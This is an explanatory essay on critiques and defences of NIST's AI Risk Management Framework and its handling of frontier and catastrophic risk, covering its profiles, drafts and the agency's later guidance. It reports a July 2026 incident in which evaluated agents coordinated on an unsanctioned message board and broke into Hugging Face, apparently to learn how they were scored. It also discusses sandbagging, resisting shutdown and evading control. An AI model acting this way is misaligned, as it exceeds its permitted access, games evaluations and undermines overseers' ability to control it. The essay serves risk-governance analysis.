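# Critiques of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework's handling of frontier and catastrophic AI risk

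## What the NIST framework asks for and what it says about catastrophic risk

The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is a voluntary guide to managing the risks of artificial intelligence. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published version 1.0 in January 2023 for any organisation that designs, develops, deploys or uses AI systems, from a small firm using a hiring tool to the few companies that build the most capable models. Critics and defenders disagree about how well a single framework for all of these organisations can deal with catastrophic risk, the possibility of very severe, society-wide harm such as mass casualties.

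NIST, part of the US Department of Commerce, develops measurement methods, technical standards and guidance. It has no regulatory power, so it cannot fine an AI developer or order a model off the market. Other authorities can still turn its guidance into law. In *NIST Releases New Draft of Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework for Comment* (2022), the law firm Faegre Drinker cites New York's 2017 cybersecurity regulation for financial companies, which used earlier NIST work as a basis.

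Congress called for the AI RMF in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. NIST issued a public request for information in July 2021, then published a concept paper that December and two full drafts in March and August 2022. It also held three workshops and took public comment on each text. NIST decided early on what attributes the framework should have, and it lists them in an appendix to *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). The framework should be voluntary and "non-prescriptive", suit any AI technology, and work under whatever laws apply to an organisation. The second draft, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), says more bluntly that the AI RMF "is not a compliance mechanism". NIST also concedes in version 1.0 that using the framework will not by itself "provide the appropriate incentives" for good risk management.

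### The four functions and the profiles

The framework's Core lists outcomes that an organisation should achieve. NIST groups them into four functions (Govern, Map, Measure and Manage), each divided into categories and numbered subcategories. Organisations may choose the categories and subcategories that suit their resources. NIST expects most organisations to start with Govern and Map, and to revisit the functions repeatedly as a system and its uses change.

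Govern covers policies, responsibilities and culture. Under Govern 2.3, for instance, senior executives take responsibility for decisions about the risks of developing and deploying AI. In Map, an organisation works out what a system is for, who will use it and whom it may hurt. Map most strongly reflects NIST's view that AI risk is sociotechnical, meaning it arises from a system and the people, institutions and setting around it. Under Map 5.1, the organisation records how likely and how large each impact is, drawing on expected use, experience with similar systems, public incident reports, outside feedback or other data.

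The Measure function covers testing and monitoring. Measure 2.6 calls for organisations to show, before deployment, that a system is safe, that it can fail safely, and that the risk remaining after safeguards does not exceed their risk tolerance, the amount of risk they will accept in pursuit of their aims. Under the Manage function, organisations use the findings to make decisions, starting in Manage 1.1 with whether development or deployment should go ahead.

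These steps are easy to picture for a hospital buying software that flags urgent scans. An executive is accountable for the purchase, staff list the ways a missed scan could harm a patient, testers measure how often the software misses one, and the hospital decides whether that rate is acceptable. A developer of a general-purpose model has to go through the same steps for a product whose uses it cannot list in advance.

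A profile adapts the functions to one sector, use or kind of system. NIST's examples include hiring and fair housing, and it also allows "cross-sectoral" profiles on matters that many industries share, such as large language models. An organisation can write one profile of its current practice and another of its target, then work on the gap between them. Other bodies can also write profiles, and NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), a web page, lists one on human rights from the State Department. NIST has since issued a Generative AI Profile. In April 2026, while version 1.0 was under revision, it released a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure, which it announced in NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*. Guidance for the most advanced models could therefore be written as a profile, without changing the main text.

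### Terms from outside the framework

Much of the vocabulary in this dispute comes from outside the NIST framework. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Google's PaLM was one in early 2022 but no longer is. The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, uses the term officially in a section headed "Secure Frontier Model Deployment".

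A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could make severe harm possible, whether or not anyone has used it that way. One example is the ability to find and exploit flaws in the software that runs a power grid. Fear of AI-enabled cyberattacks motivated the June order, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm on the scale of a society, as when a group relies on a model's help to make and release a deadly pathogen.

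Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system, for example because the system has copied itself to computers that its operators cannot reach. This can happen without a malicious user. xAI (2025), the developer of the Grok models, treats malicious use and loss of control as the two major categories in its risk framework.

Since an executive order of 29 September 2026, official policy has been to write "Super Intelligence" (SI) instead of "AI" in federal documents. *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes the order.

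### The sentence about stopping

The word "catastrophic" occurs once in version 1.0, in section 1.2.3 on setting priorities among risks. NIST says there that when an AI system presents "unacceptable negative risk levels", its development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner until risks can be sufficiently ...". It gives three examples: significant negative impacts are imminent, severe harms are occurring, or "catastrophic risks are present".

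The framework's call to stop work when an AI system's risks are unacceptable is strong for a voluntary guide. It covers development as well as deployment, so a company might have to stop work on a model it has not yet released. It also applies before a catastrophe occurs, since the framework lists harm that has already begun as a separate case.

This sentence is hard to apply because NIST does not define "catastrophic" or say how probable a disaster must be before the risk counts as present. Read literally, it would require a developer to shelve any model with even a slight chance of contributing to mass casualties, while a loose reading would never require any developer to do so. A risk threshold, meaning a level of capability or risk, fixed in advance, at which a developer must add safeguards or stop, would settle which reading applies, but version 1.0 sets none. The sentence also appears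 only in the explanatory first part of the document and not in the Core's subcategories, so a team that works only from the Core's tables could miss it.

In Section 1.2.2, NIST says that the AI RMF "does not prescribe risk tolerance", because acceptable risk depends heavily on context and the particular use. Organisations should follow the law and the norms of their sector where these exist, and otherwise "should define reasonable risk tolerance" themselves. NIST admits that tolerances for AI are hard to specify, and that until this is resolved, a risk management framework may not be "readily applicable" in some contexts.

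That choice affects several parts of the Core. An organisation determines its tolerance in Map 1.5, compares the remaining risk with it in Measure 2.6, and decides whether to proceed in Manage 1.1. A developer with a generous tolerance could complete every step and release a model that outsiders think reckless. The more natural reading of section 1.2.3 seems to be that it sets a limit for everybody, because it lists catastrophic risk as unacceptable without mentioning the organisation's own tolerance. But the developer still has to judge whether it has reached that limit, and Manage 1.1 supplies no criterion. It pairs the decision to proceed with the question of whether the system achieves its intended purposes, and does not mention severity.

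The phrase "loss of control" does not appear in version 1.0. The closest subcategory is Manage 2.4, which calls for organisations to have mechanisms, and people responsible for them, to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" systems whose performance or outcomes are "inconsistent with intended use". In its section on safety, NIST also recommends the ability to shut down or modify a system that departs from expected behaviour. Both are sensible precautions for a developer worried about loss of control, but they depend on the shutdown mechanism working. Critics worry most about a system that evades or resists deactivation, and version 1.0 contains no test for this.

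Developers concerned with catastrophic risk can also draw on other parts of the framework. Measure 3.2 covers tracking risks that are hard to assess with available techniques, and Manage 2.3 covers responding to previously unknown risks. In an appendix on how AI differs from ordinary software, NIST lists the difficulty of predicting how large pre-trained models will fail when they show emergent properties, meaning unplanned behaviour that appears as models grow.

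### What survived from the concept paper

NIST's earlier *AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper* (2021) used plainer language. Its overview lists evaluating effects that are "long-term, low probability, systemic, and high impact" as an example of AI's unique challenges. It says that anyone tackling possible "catastrophic risks to society" should consider the combined risk from "low probability, high consequence effects" and the "alignment of ever more powerful advanced AI systems". Alignment here means getting a system to pursue the objectives people intend.

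The passage closely follows the *Response to the request for Information* from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of powerful technologies. The institute had written of "catastrophic or even existential risks" and of "advanced or general AI systems"; NIST dropped "existential" and "general" and kept most of the rest. The institute argued that small probabilities add up when a product is widely used. A rare failure in self-driving cars becomes a regular event across a large fleet, and a recommendation algorithm that radicalises 0.1% of its users can still change a society. It also raised a separate concern about alignment, that general systems become unsafe or unpredictable when their objectives diverge from what people meant.

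Other commenters also liked the passage. The Association for Computing Machinery's US Technology Policy Committee (ACM USTPC) endorsed it but doubted that a voluntary framework would be enough to create trust in AI.

Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022), in *Response to NIST AI RMF Initial Draft*, found no clear counterpart to it in the March 2022 draft and asked NIST to put it back. They argued that general-purpose models can underpin many applications at once, so one flaw could cause failures in several high-stakes fields together. They also pointed out that NIST had a precedent, because its guidance on assessing risks to information systems already includes a rating for a "catastrophic adverse effect". The Future of Life Institute made the same request and also wanted clear guidance on when an organisation should stop developing a system or decide not to deploy it.

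The second draft, in August 2022, included the sentence about stopping. UC Berkeley's *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (2022) records its wording at the time and urges NIST to keep it. Most of the response's signatories had also signed the earlier Berkeley letter. NIST kept the sentence but changed it. The draft referred to "some cases" in which a system "presents the highest risk", while version 1.0 drops "some" and refers to unacceptable risk. This makes the rule firmer, since every organisation has a highest risk, which may be trivial. Another edit weakens the rule. In the draft, work should cease until people have sufficiently "mitigated" the risks, and in version 1.0 until they have "managed" them. Mitigating a risk means reducing it, but managing it can also mean accepting it, since Manage 1.3 includes "accepting" among the possible responses. NIST probably did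 not mean that a company could accept a catastrophic risk and carry on, but the final wording rules this out less clearly than the draft did.

NIST adopted smaller suggestions from the same letter. The Berkeley group had objected that the phrase "Deployed product is demonstrated to be safe" might let a developer put off safety testing until after release, and the final Measure 2.6 refers to the system "to be deployed". The group also asked NIST to mention abuse and misuse in the security section, and version 1.0 does.

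Version 1.0 keeps the concept paper's idea that a catastrophic risk can be a reason to stop, and states it more firmly. But it replaces the reference to low-probability, high-consequence effects with a neutral list, in which AI risks, "like risks for other types of technology", may be long- or short-term, high- or low-probability, systemic or localised, high- or low-impact. It also drops the call to align ever more powerful systems, and mentions aligning only people's decisions with their values, or one standard with another. NIST had known about severe risk since 2021, so the thin treatment in version 1.0 is hard to explain as an oversight.

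Some critics want NIST to add guidance for frontier models, with tests and thresholds that define when the framework's sentence about stopping applies. Defenders of the current framework reply that risk depends on who uses a system and where, and that a flexible framework can cover new dangers without a fixed list of them. Others think the wording matters less than the fact that the framework is voluntary. They want binding standards, which recent laws on frontier developers have begun to provide.

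## The case that the guidance is too general for frontier models

Critics who want guidance written for frontier models mostly object that NIST wrote the AI RMF with a different kind of product in mind, not that the framework is wrong. They argue that it starts from a system's intended use, but a general-purpose model has no single intended use. The framework also leaves developers to decide how much risk is too much. It mentions very severe risks but offers little help with them, and the supplements NIST has issued since deal mostly with harms that are already happening.

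### Intended use

Risk management usually begins with a product's intended use. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) reviewed each stage of the process and concluded that most AI risk standards predate frontier AI and address narrow systems, which are built for a limited task. Their examples are the international standards ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001, but they also count the AI RMF among the frameworks that stress intended use. Developers of frontier models also have to consider foreseeable misuse, and methods for doing so are immature because what a model can do depends on the prompt, the attached tools and the surrounding software. According to Ziosi and colleagues, most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

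GPT-4 was an early test of the framework. OpenAI released the model in March 2023, two months after version 1.0. The Federation of American Scientists' *How Do OpenAI's Efforts To Make GPT-4 "Safer" Stack Up* compared the company's preparations with NIST's functions, without suggesting that OpenAI had used them. They matched fairly well. OpenAI picked areas of concern for more than 50 outside experts to probe, which corresponds to Map. The experts' findings and internal metrics for problems such as hate speech correspond to Measure. OpenAI then trained the model on human ratings of its answers to make bad outputs rarer, which corresponds to Manage.

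OpenAI recorded remaining failures in its own safety document, and the Alignment Research Center, one of the outside testers, called the testing so far insufficient. The AI RMF offered no way to settle whether OpenAI had done enough to manage GPT-4's risks. Manage 1.1 depends on whether a system achieves its intended purpose, but OpenAI did not expect to know GPT-4's full range of uses when it released the model. NIST also recommends evaluating the costs of failure "regularly", but does not specify how often or what cost is too high.

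The Federation of American Scientists accepted that this openness was deliberate and wanted Congress to give NIST money for metrics and test facilities. Its comparison covers one model, using public documents, and frontier models have changed a lot since. But a developer can still do recognisable work under each function without outsiders being able to tell whether it did enough. The critics slightly overstate their point about intended use. Map 1.1 also covers potential uses and settings, and NIST has since suggested that developers of generative AI document foreseeable misuse, although for a frontier model there is no clear point at which that list would be complete.

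### Thresholds and rare disasters

Version 1.0 lets each organisation set its own risk tolerance. When NIST was preparing a supplement on generative AI, Schuett, Koessler and Anderljung (2024), three researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit in Oxford, proposed a more specific approach to NIST. Their *Response to the RFI related to NIST's assignments under the Executive Order* recommended that developers of the most capable models decide in advance which test results would indicate an unacceptable risk without added safeguards.

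A rule like this is clear, but a model could pass every test and still be dangerous. The GovAI researchers therefore wanted developers to also estimate the risk itself and compare it with a limit they had already set. A developer might deploy a model only if it raises the chance of a biological weapons attack on US soil by no more than 0.1%. The researchers borrowed this combination of methods from industries such as nuclear power, where operators follow detailed rules and must also keep the estimated risk of a radiation leak below 1 in 100,000 per year.

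AI developers are less able than nuclear engineers to produce such numbers. Schuett and colleagues concede that methods for estimating these risks are still under development and that the link between test results and real harm is unclear. A limit of 0.1% could therefore look far more precise than the estimate behind it. They argue for using one anyway because it forces developers to state their assumptions, and they want developers to publish their safety policies so that outsiders can hold them to account.

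The Foundation for American Innovation's *NIST's Artificial Intelligence Framework Should Address Low-Probability, High-Impact Risks* (2022), a response to the first draft of the AI RMF, argued that such risks should be central to the framework and cited COVID-19 as a lesson in failing to prepare for them. Its examples include cyberattacks or malfunctions in AI systems that support decisions in energy, transport and healthcare.

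Rare catastrophic risks are easy to miss. A one-in-10,000 annual chance of an accident that kills ten million people amounts to 1,000 expected deaths a year, which would put it among the worst risks any company runs. Yet a team that relied on past uses and incident reports, two of the sources listed in Map 5.1, would find nothing to record in almost every year. Map 5.1 also allows "other data", so a team could still count such a risk, but the framework gives little help in doing so.

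Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022) make a more careful case that the guidance is too general in *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management*. In a February 2023 revision, after version 1.0 of the framework came out, they credit NIST with prompting users to think about harm to society as a whole. But they say NIST has treated catastrophic risk more as a challenge than as a subject for detailed guidance. They assumed NIST lacked the resources to write that guidance, so they drafted some themselves.

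Under the Berkeley group's draft, developers would identify unintended uses and misuses under Map, then deal with them under Manage. The draft also includes a scale for rating how large an impact would be. The scale closely follows a table in NIST's existing guide to risk assessment, but the group widened "Nation" to "Nation or society as a whole" and added factors that could lead to severe or catastrophic consequences. The accompanying list of impacts includes the loss of a whole critical infrastructure sector.

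The scale rates severity but leaves users to estimate likelihood, which is often harder. The group also required its proposed guidance to be clear, affordable, possible to check and likely to stay useful for ten years. It put some of the ideas closest to loss of control on a list for later work instead, including ways to measure whether a system's behaviour matches its designers' goals and whether it could repeatedly improve itself. So even NIST's critics did not have guidance on these subjects ready for version 1.0.

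### What the Generative AI Profile covers

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (AI 600-1), published in July 2024, is the best test of the claim that NIST's supplements focus on present harms. It lists twelve risks.

Two of the twelve risks could plainly lead to mass casualties or comparable damage. One is easier access to information or design capabilities for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The other is information security, which includes the use of AI to find and exploit software flaws. A third, information integrity, covers large-scale disinformation and might belong with them, depending on how harmful one thinks disinformation can be.

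The other nine are mostly familiar problems with products already in use:

- confabulation, meaning false statements that a model presents with confidence
- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- data privacy
- environmental impacts
- harmful bias and homogenisation
- people's over-reliance on AI systems or emotional attachment to them
- intellectual property
- obscene or abusive content
- poorly vetted components from suppliers

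So the critics are right about the balance of the list, though some of these harms are serious and a few could become very large. NIST does address catastrophic misuse. For CBRN weapons, it suggests that developers write a test plan before building highly capable models, involve national security professionals where a system may raise national security risks, check how the model handles requests about weapons, and review training data for dangerous information. It also suggests a plan to halt development or deployment if the risk is unacceptable, and minimum thresholds for approving deployment, though it does not say what those thresholds should be.

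At the time, NIST was not very concerned that language models would help people make biological or chemical weapons. It cited recent studies in which the models gave would-be attackers minimal help beyond what a search engine offers, and noted that making a weapon still takes expertise, materials and infrastructure. It also warned that specialised biological and chemical design tools might do more than chatbots can. Those studies covered models from 2023 and early 2024, so they are weak evidence about current ones.

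Loss of control is not among the twelve risks, and no suggested action addresses it directly, though a few come close. NIST recommends protocols for deactivating systems and includes "autonomous agents" in a long list of security threats to assess. One action has developers evaluate whether "the model may misuse" CBRN information or cyber capabilities. This wording suggests that the model itself could be the one misusing them, but NIST does not develop the idea.

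The omission follows from NIST's decision to limit the profile to risks with an existing empirical basis and leave out "speculative risks" that might arise in more advanced systems. That rule is defensible for a standards body, which needs to recommend things people can test, but it works badly for a risk that developers need to control before the first serious case.

NIST's working group also focused on four topics: governance, testing before deployment, incident disclosure and content provenance (tracing where a text or image came from). As a result, the suggested actions cover the framework's subcategories unevenly. Under Map 5.1, on the likelihood and size of impacts, the first two actions are about provenance. Measure 3.2, on risks that are hard to measure, has a single action, to set up processes for identifying emergent risks. There are no actions for Map 1.5, where an organisation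 determines its risk tolerance, or Manage 1.1, where it decides whether to proceed. NIST says it may add missing subcategories later.

The profile contains tests for dangerous capabilities, outside evaluations and threat modelling, in which a developer works out who might cause harm and how. Schuett and colleagues at GovAI had requested all three five months earlier. But the profile does not include evasion of human control, which they wanted in the threat models, or the tests they suggested for whether a model can copy itself and acquire resources.

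### NIST's draft guidance on misuse

NIST went into much more detail in a second document, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), known as AI 800-1. A dual-use foundation model is a broadly capable model that could pose a serious risk to security or public health. The draft came from NIST's AI Safety Institute, which has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

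The document has seven objectives, from identifying possible misuse to disclosing how the developer manages it. Before training a model, a developer would study similar models already in use and write threat profiles. Each profile would set out who might misuse the model, the steps they would need to complete, and which of those steps the model could help with. The developer would then estimate how much risk the model adds beyond what attackers can already do with other tools.

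The advice on testing is specific. Testers should try to get the best performance from the model, since an attacker would. Red teams, which try to defeat the safeguards, should know at least as much about the model as an attacker could. If a stolen model would be dangerous, the developer should proceed only once it has adequately addressed the risk of theft, and should adjust or halt development if that risk rises. Appendices apply the approach to chemical and biological weapons and to cyberattacks.

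AI 800-1 addresses much of the complaint about generality, at least for misuse. But it still has developers weigh risks against their own tolerance, and it excludes accidental harm. It therefore leaves out loss of control, even though the executive order behind the draft defines dual-use foundation models to include those that could evade human control "through means of deception or obfuscation", a definition NIST quotes in full.

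The draft also seems to have stalled. NIST took comments on it until 15 March 2025 (NIST, *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*), and no final version appears to have followed. A March 2026 update to Werner's *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (2024) describes the project as active, but only as of August 2025. Developers can still use the draft, though it carries less weight than a finished document.

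### The Berkeley profile

A group centred on UC Berkeley has written the fullest version of the guidance the critics want. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) follows the AI RMF's structure but is mainly for developers of large, state-of-the-art models. The group published version 1.0 in 2023 and version 1.1 in January 2025.

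The Berkeley profile treats nine steps as the minimum, including two for the subcategories that NIST's Generative AI Profile skips. Under Map 1.5, developers set thresholds "to prevent unacceptable risks". The Berkeley profile quotes NIST's sentence about stopping as an example, which moves it from the AI RMF's explanatory text into a numbered step. Under Manage 1.1, developers check all nine steps whenever they decide whether to proceed with a major stage of development, deployment or investment. A company would therefore make this check before paying for a large training run and again before release.

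Other steps have developers look for foreseeable misuse, test for dangerous capabilities and track important risks that they cannot yet measure. Under Map 5.1, the harms to consider include "loss of understanding and control" of an AI system in the real world. Version 1.1 also covers sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test. This can make a threshold based on test results useless because the results are too low. The profile makes it harder for developers to avoid deciding what level of risk would make them stop, but they still have to choose that level themselves.

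In *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems?*, Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2023) also tried out version 1.0 on four released models (GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Llama 2). They rated how far each developer had fulfilled each step as high, medium or low, or as unclear where they found too little information. They used only public sources and made their ratings after the models were released, whereas a developer would apply the steps while building the model.

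These tests show that an outsider can use the profile to ask pointed questions about a real model, but they are weaker evidence of how safe the model is. A company could get a poor or unclear rating despite careful private work, or look better than it was by publishing a lot. The tests also did not examine whether following the steps reduces harm, which would require comparing developers that used the profile with similar ones that did not. Barrett and colleagues call the guidance imperfect and insufficient on its own, and want lawmakers to make such standards mandatory.

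### The July 2026 break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents (AI systems that can take a series of actions by themselves to reach a goal) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

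Suppose a developer had planned that evaluation using the AI RMF. Under the Map function, it would have recorded the purpose, to test the agents' abilities in a closed setting, and then estimated what could go wrong. Past incidents would have been a poor guide to how more than a thousand agents might behave together. The developer would also have had to decide what chance of a break-out it could accept, and NIST gives no figure for that.

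The Measure function fits this case awkwardly because Measure 2.6 is mainly about showing that a system is safe to deploy, and in July the danger came from the evaluation itself. A developer could read the subcategory as covering the safety of its test environment, but it would have to work out on its own how to show that the agents could not get out.

The Manage function is more useful. Under Manage 2.4, the developer would have someone responsible for shutting the agents down, and under Manage 4.3, it would tell those affected. It is less clear whether the developer should also stop developing the model, because the framework calls for stopping when severe harm is occurring but does not specify whether a break-in at another company is severe enough.

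The Berkeley profile would have prompted developers to consider loss of control and dangerous emergent behaviour before the test, under Map 5.1, and to look for unexpected behaviour under Measure 1.1. Its suggested controls include incremental scale-up, which here might mean running ten agents, then a hundred, before running a thousand. This could have exposed the message board while the group was small, although some behaviour may appear only in large groups. The profile does not specify how much isolation is enough, and Barrett and colleagues list agentic systems among the subjects for future versions.

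NIST has since published guidance that applies much more directly to frontier models. In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA) released *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. NIST's contribution came from a centre called CAISSI, apparently CAISI under a new name.

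The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed them to take and that get around limits meant to define their task or keep humans in charge. The July break-in appears to fit this definition. Developers should monitor for unexpected activity, secure the monitors, shut down unwanted activity, and verify and strengthen containment before restarting the agents. They should also notify the government and coordinate with affected parties.

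This is the clearest sign that NIST can write usable guidance on at least some forms of loss of control, which it had left out of both the Generative AI Profile and AI 800-1. NIST extended its cybersecurity guidance, including the Cybersecurity Framework, instead of adding a profile to the AI RMF. More guidance may follow, as NIST's 2 November bulletin, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists new resources to help model developers prepare for incidents as an area for future work.

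## The case for a flexible, sociotechnical framework

Defenders of the AI RMF most like the broad design that frontier critics object to. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) describes the framework as "non-sector-specific, and use-case agnostic", so that organisations of any size can adapt it to their own systems. Defenders argue that a general framework will be more widely adopted than a specialised one and can change as the science does. They also think it draws attention to the people and settings that turn a model's output into harm.

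### One vocabulary for everyone

A hospital may buy a model to summarise patients' notes, and a bank may buy the same model to answer customers' questions. If the hospital, the bank and the developer all follow the AI RMF, they mean the same thing by mapping or measuring a risk. The developer can then prepare one set of test results instead of answering a different questionnaire for each customer. When version 1.0 came out, the World Privacy Forum, a civil-society group, expected the framework to "help harmonize baseline definitions" and workflows (*NIST releases milestone AI Risk Management Framework to foster trustworthy AI ecosystems*). Profiles can add the detail each sector needs.

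In Brookings' *NIST’s AI Risk Management Framework plants a flag in the AI debate* (2023), Cameron Kerry, a former Commerce Department official, bases much of the case for the framework on NIST's record. Kerry points to the agency's 2014 Cybersecurity Framework, which also has core functions, subcategories and profiles. A large majority of US companies have applied it, as have the Bank of England and Siemens, and it is available in 15 languages. The federal government and 20 states require their agencies to use it. Kerry suggests that the AI RMF's non-binding status could be "a feature, not a drawback", because a guide without penalties can apply to every organisation without burdening the wrong ones. A law has to define what it covers, and EU negotiators were stuck at the time on how to treat general-purpose AI, whose risk depends on how people apply it.

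Kerry also gives a counterexample, NIST's 2020 Privacy Framework, which had much less influence because European and Californian privacy laws had already led companies to build compliance programmes. The AI RMF arrived before most AI law. That advantage has shrunk for frontier developers, who now face AI laws, so the Privacy Framework may be the better guide to the AI RMF's future influence on them.

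The comparison with cybersecurity has another weakness. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Response to "Request for Information"* supported a voluntary framework but called it a "monumental undertaking". NIST's earlier frameworks mostly dealt with a single kind of digital risk, and Congress was in effect asking for one that covered digital risks in general. Security teams can also check their practices against a long history of breaches, while no developer has comparable experience of AI catastrophes.

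Wide adoption matters less for catastrophic risk than for a risk like biased hiring software. Thousands of employers use such software, so guidance has to reach many of them to be effective. Only a few companies build frontier models, and guidance for them could be long, technical and useless to everybody else. Their customers might still press them for evidence of safety, but a bank is more likely to ask whether a model gives wrong answers about mortgages than whether it could help someone build a weapon. Adoption is also weak evidence that the framework reduces harm. NIST's roadmap for the AI RMF lists measuring the framework's effectiveness as a priority for future work.

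### What NIST added in 2026

The argument for a common text is stronger if profiles and supporting documents supply the detail that the text lacks. The Berkeley profile, which NIST did not write, shows that a profile can give frontier developers specific advice. NIST's own additions to the framework in 2026 have been broader.

The planned profile for critical infrastructure is the most relevant to catastrophic risk. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) addresses operators of essential services such as power and water. It calls for AI in these settings to fail safely, "degrade gracefully" when conditions worsen, and withstand deliberate attempts to fool it. Its examples include AI agents that respond to cyberattacks on their own and robots with redundant safety systems. The profile would also help operators explain their requirements to suppliers.

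A failure across a power grid could cause mass casualties, so this guidance could prevent some catastrophes. But it covers AI that an operator has chosen to install. It would do little to protect a plant that has no AI if someone attacked the plant using a frontier model. Sheh and Stanley do not propose steps for that model's developer to take before release.

NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) introduces a draft, AI 200-2, which the agency opened for comment in August. TEVV stands for testing, evaluation, verification and validation. An organisation starts from its own objectives and works through four stages to assemble tests that provide the data it wants. A frontier developer could test whether its agents can escape a closed environment, and a retailer could check a chatbot's advice on refunds. NIST lets each organisation decide what to test, so the draft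 helps with catastrophic risk only if an organisation is already looking for it.

A NIST draft from July 2026 lists fields that developers should or could fill in when they publish documentation about their models and datasets. NIST calls it a "zero draft", a preliminary text that it will later offer to a private standards body. Good documentation could help outsiders notice that a frontier developer had skipped an important test. But the benefit for catastrophic risk is indirect, because a company can disclose a risk in full and still take it.

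NIST has put more of its model-specific work outside the AI RMF. In NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, CAISI asked for comments on AI 800-2, a draft on testing language models and agents with automated benchmarks. A security draft that NIST (2026) announced on 9 November classifies attacks on AI agents and ways to counter them. Both drafts could help a frontier developer, but they do not show that the framework's own profiles are filling the gap.

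### Where harm arises

Defenders of a sociotechnical approach argue that it is a mistake to rely on lists of dangerous capabilities, which describe what a model could do but omit who would want to do it and what would stand in their way. They see a similar mistake in the response to Hurricane Katrina, which killed nearly 1,400 people in 2005. Weak public services and crumbling infrastructure contributed to the deaths along with the broken levees, so the $14.5 billion flood-control system built afterwards addressed only part of the problem. Safeguards inside a model can also be less effective than they seem, since an attacker can switch to another model and long conversations can weaken safety training.

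NIST takes the same view and includes a system's "interactions with other AI systems" in its account of sociotechnical risk. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the World Internet Conference, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) also conclude that risks arise across tools, organisations and social networks as well as from single outputs. They expect the boundary of frontier AI to move with the tools and permissions people give a model.

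This argument works best for misuse of a released model. Controls on laboratory equipment and dangerous materials can hinder someone who wants to spread a pathogen, whichever model they use. A hospital with good backups will suffer less from AI-written malware than one without. But attackers will not assess the risks of their own use, and a developer that releases a model's weights (the numbers learned in training that make it work) for anyone to download cannot take them back after finding out what people do with them. The developer therefore has to test what the model could do for an attacker before releasing it.

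A model's weights can be stolen before it has any users, so guidance for hospitals or banks does not help. A sociotechnical view of the developer is more useful, because a thief may exploit a careless contractor or a dishonest employee as well as a software flaw. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile*, a preliminary draft, extends the Cybersecurity Framework to AI, and NIST envisions organisations using it with the AI RMF, according to the consultancy KPMG. But the right level of protection depends on what a thief could do with the weights. A model that can find flaws in a power grid's software needs far stronger security than one that sorts photographs, and the developer needs capability tests to know how dangerous its model is.

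The break-in of July 2026 also started inside a developer, during an evaluation. Much depended on the setting, including how many agents ran at once, what they could reach and whether anyone was watching their message board. NIST's idea of sociotechnical risk fits this well. But the developer would also have to know how capable the agents were to decide how strong the containment should be.

Context therefore matters for all these risks, provided it includes the developer's own staff, security and test systems. If organisations assessed only how they use a finished product, nobody would be responsible for stolen model weights or for agents still being tested. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh combine attention to context with capability tests. They prioritise a fast response to harms that are frequent and spread quickly. Where the damage could be widespread and hard to reverse, they want developers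 to test for dangerous capabilities before deployment, set thresholds in advance and keep the ability to shut the system down.

### Keeping up with the science

Flexibility may also suit a field in which tests keep changing. In its July 2025 outline, *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI TEVV*, NIST explained that testing methods were changing too much for it to prescribe specific ones. It planned a general standard to help people design tests for their own systems.

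Industry groups welcomed this flexibility. TechNet (2025), an advocacy group of technology executives whose members include leading AI developers, praised NIST for offering "an overarching framework" instead of mandating methods. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *C TEC Comment Zero Draft TEVV*, Richards (2025) similarly argued that voluntary standards leave room for rapid technological change.

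Members of both groups have an interest in light obligations, but the groups asked for more specific guidance than NIST had planned. They wanted NIST to move adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system fail, from an appendix into the main text. They also asked for guidance on AI agents and a standard way to classify the severity of failures. TechNet suggested checking whether an agent keeps to its intended objectives under adversarial pressure, and adapting the scoring system that security teams already use for software flaws. These requests overlap with those of the frontier critics. The Berkeley group had drafted its own severity scale, so both camps might accept a common measure of how bad a failure could be.

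They disagree more about thresholds. A rule that applies only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing could miss a smaller model that later reaches the same capabilities, and Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh avoid such cut-offs in their definition of frontier AI. This is a good reason not to write one number into a permanent rule, but a weaker objection to the GovAI researchers' proposal that developers set thresholds before testing, because a developer can revise its own threshold as the science improves. NIST's roadmap lists guidance on "reasonable risk tolerances" among its priorities, so the agency evidently thinks it can offer useful advice without setting a single limit for everyone.

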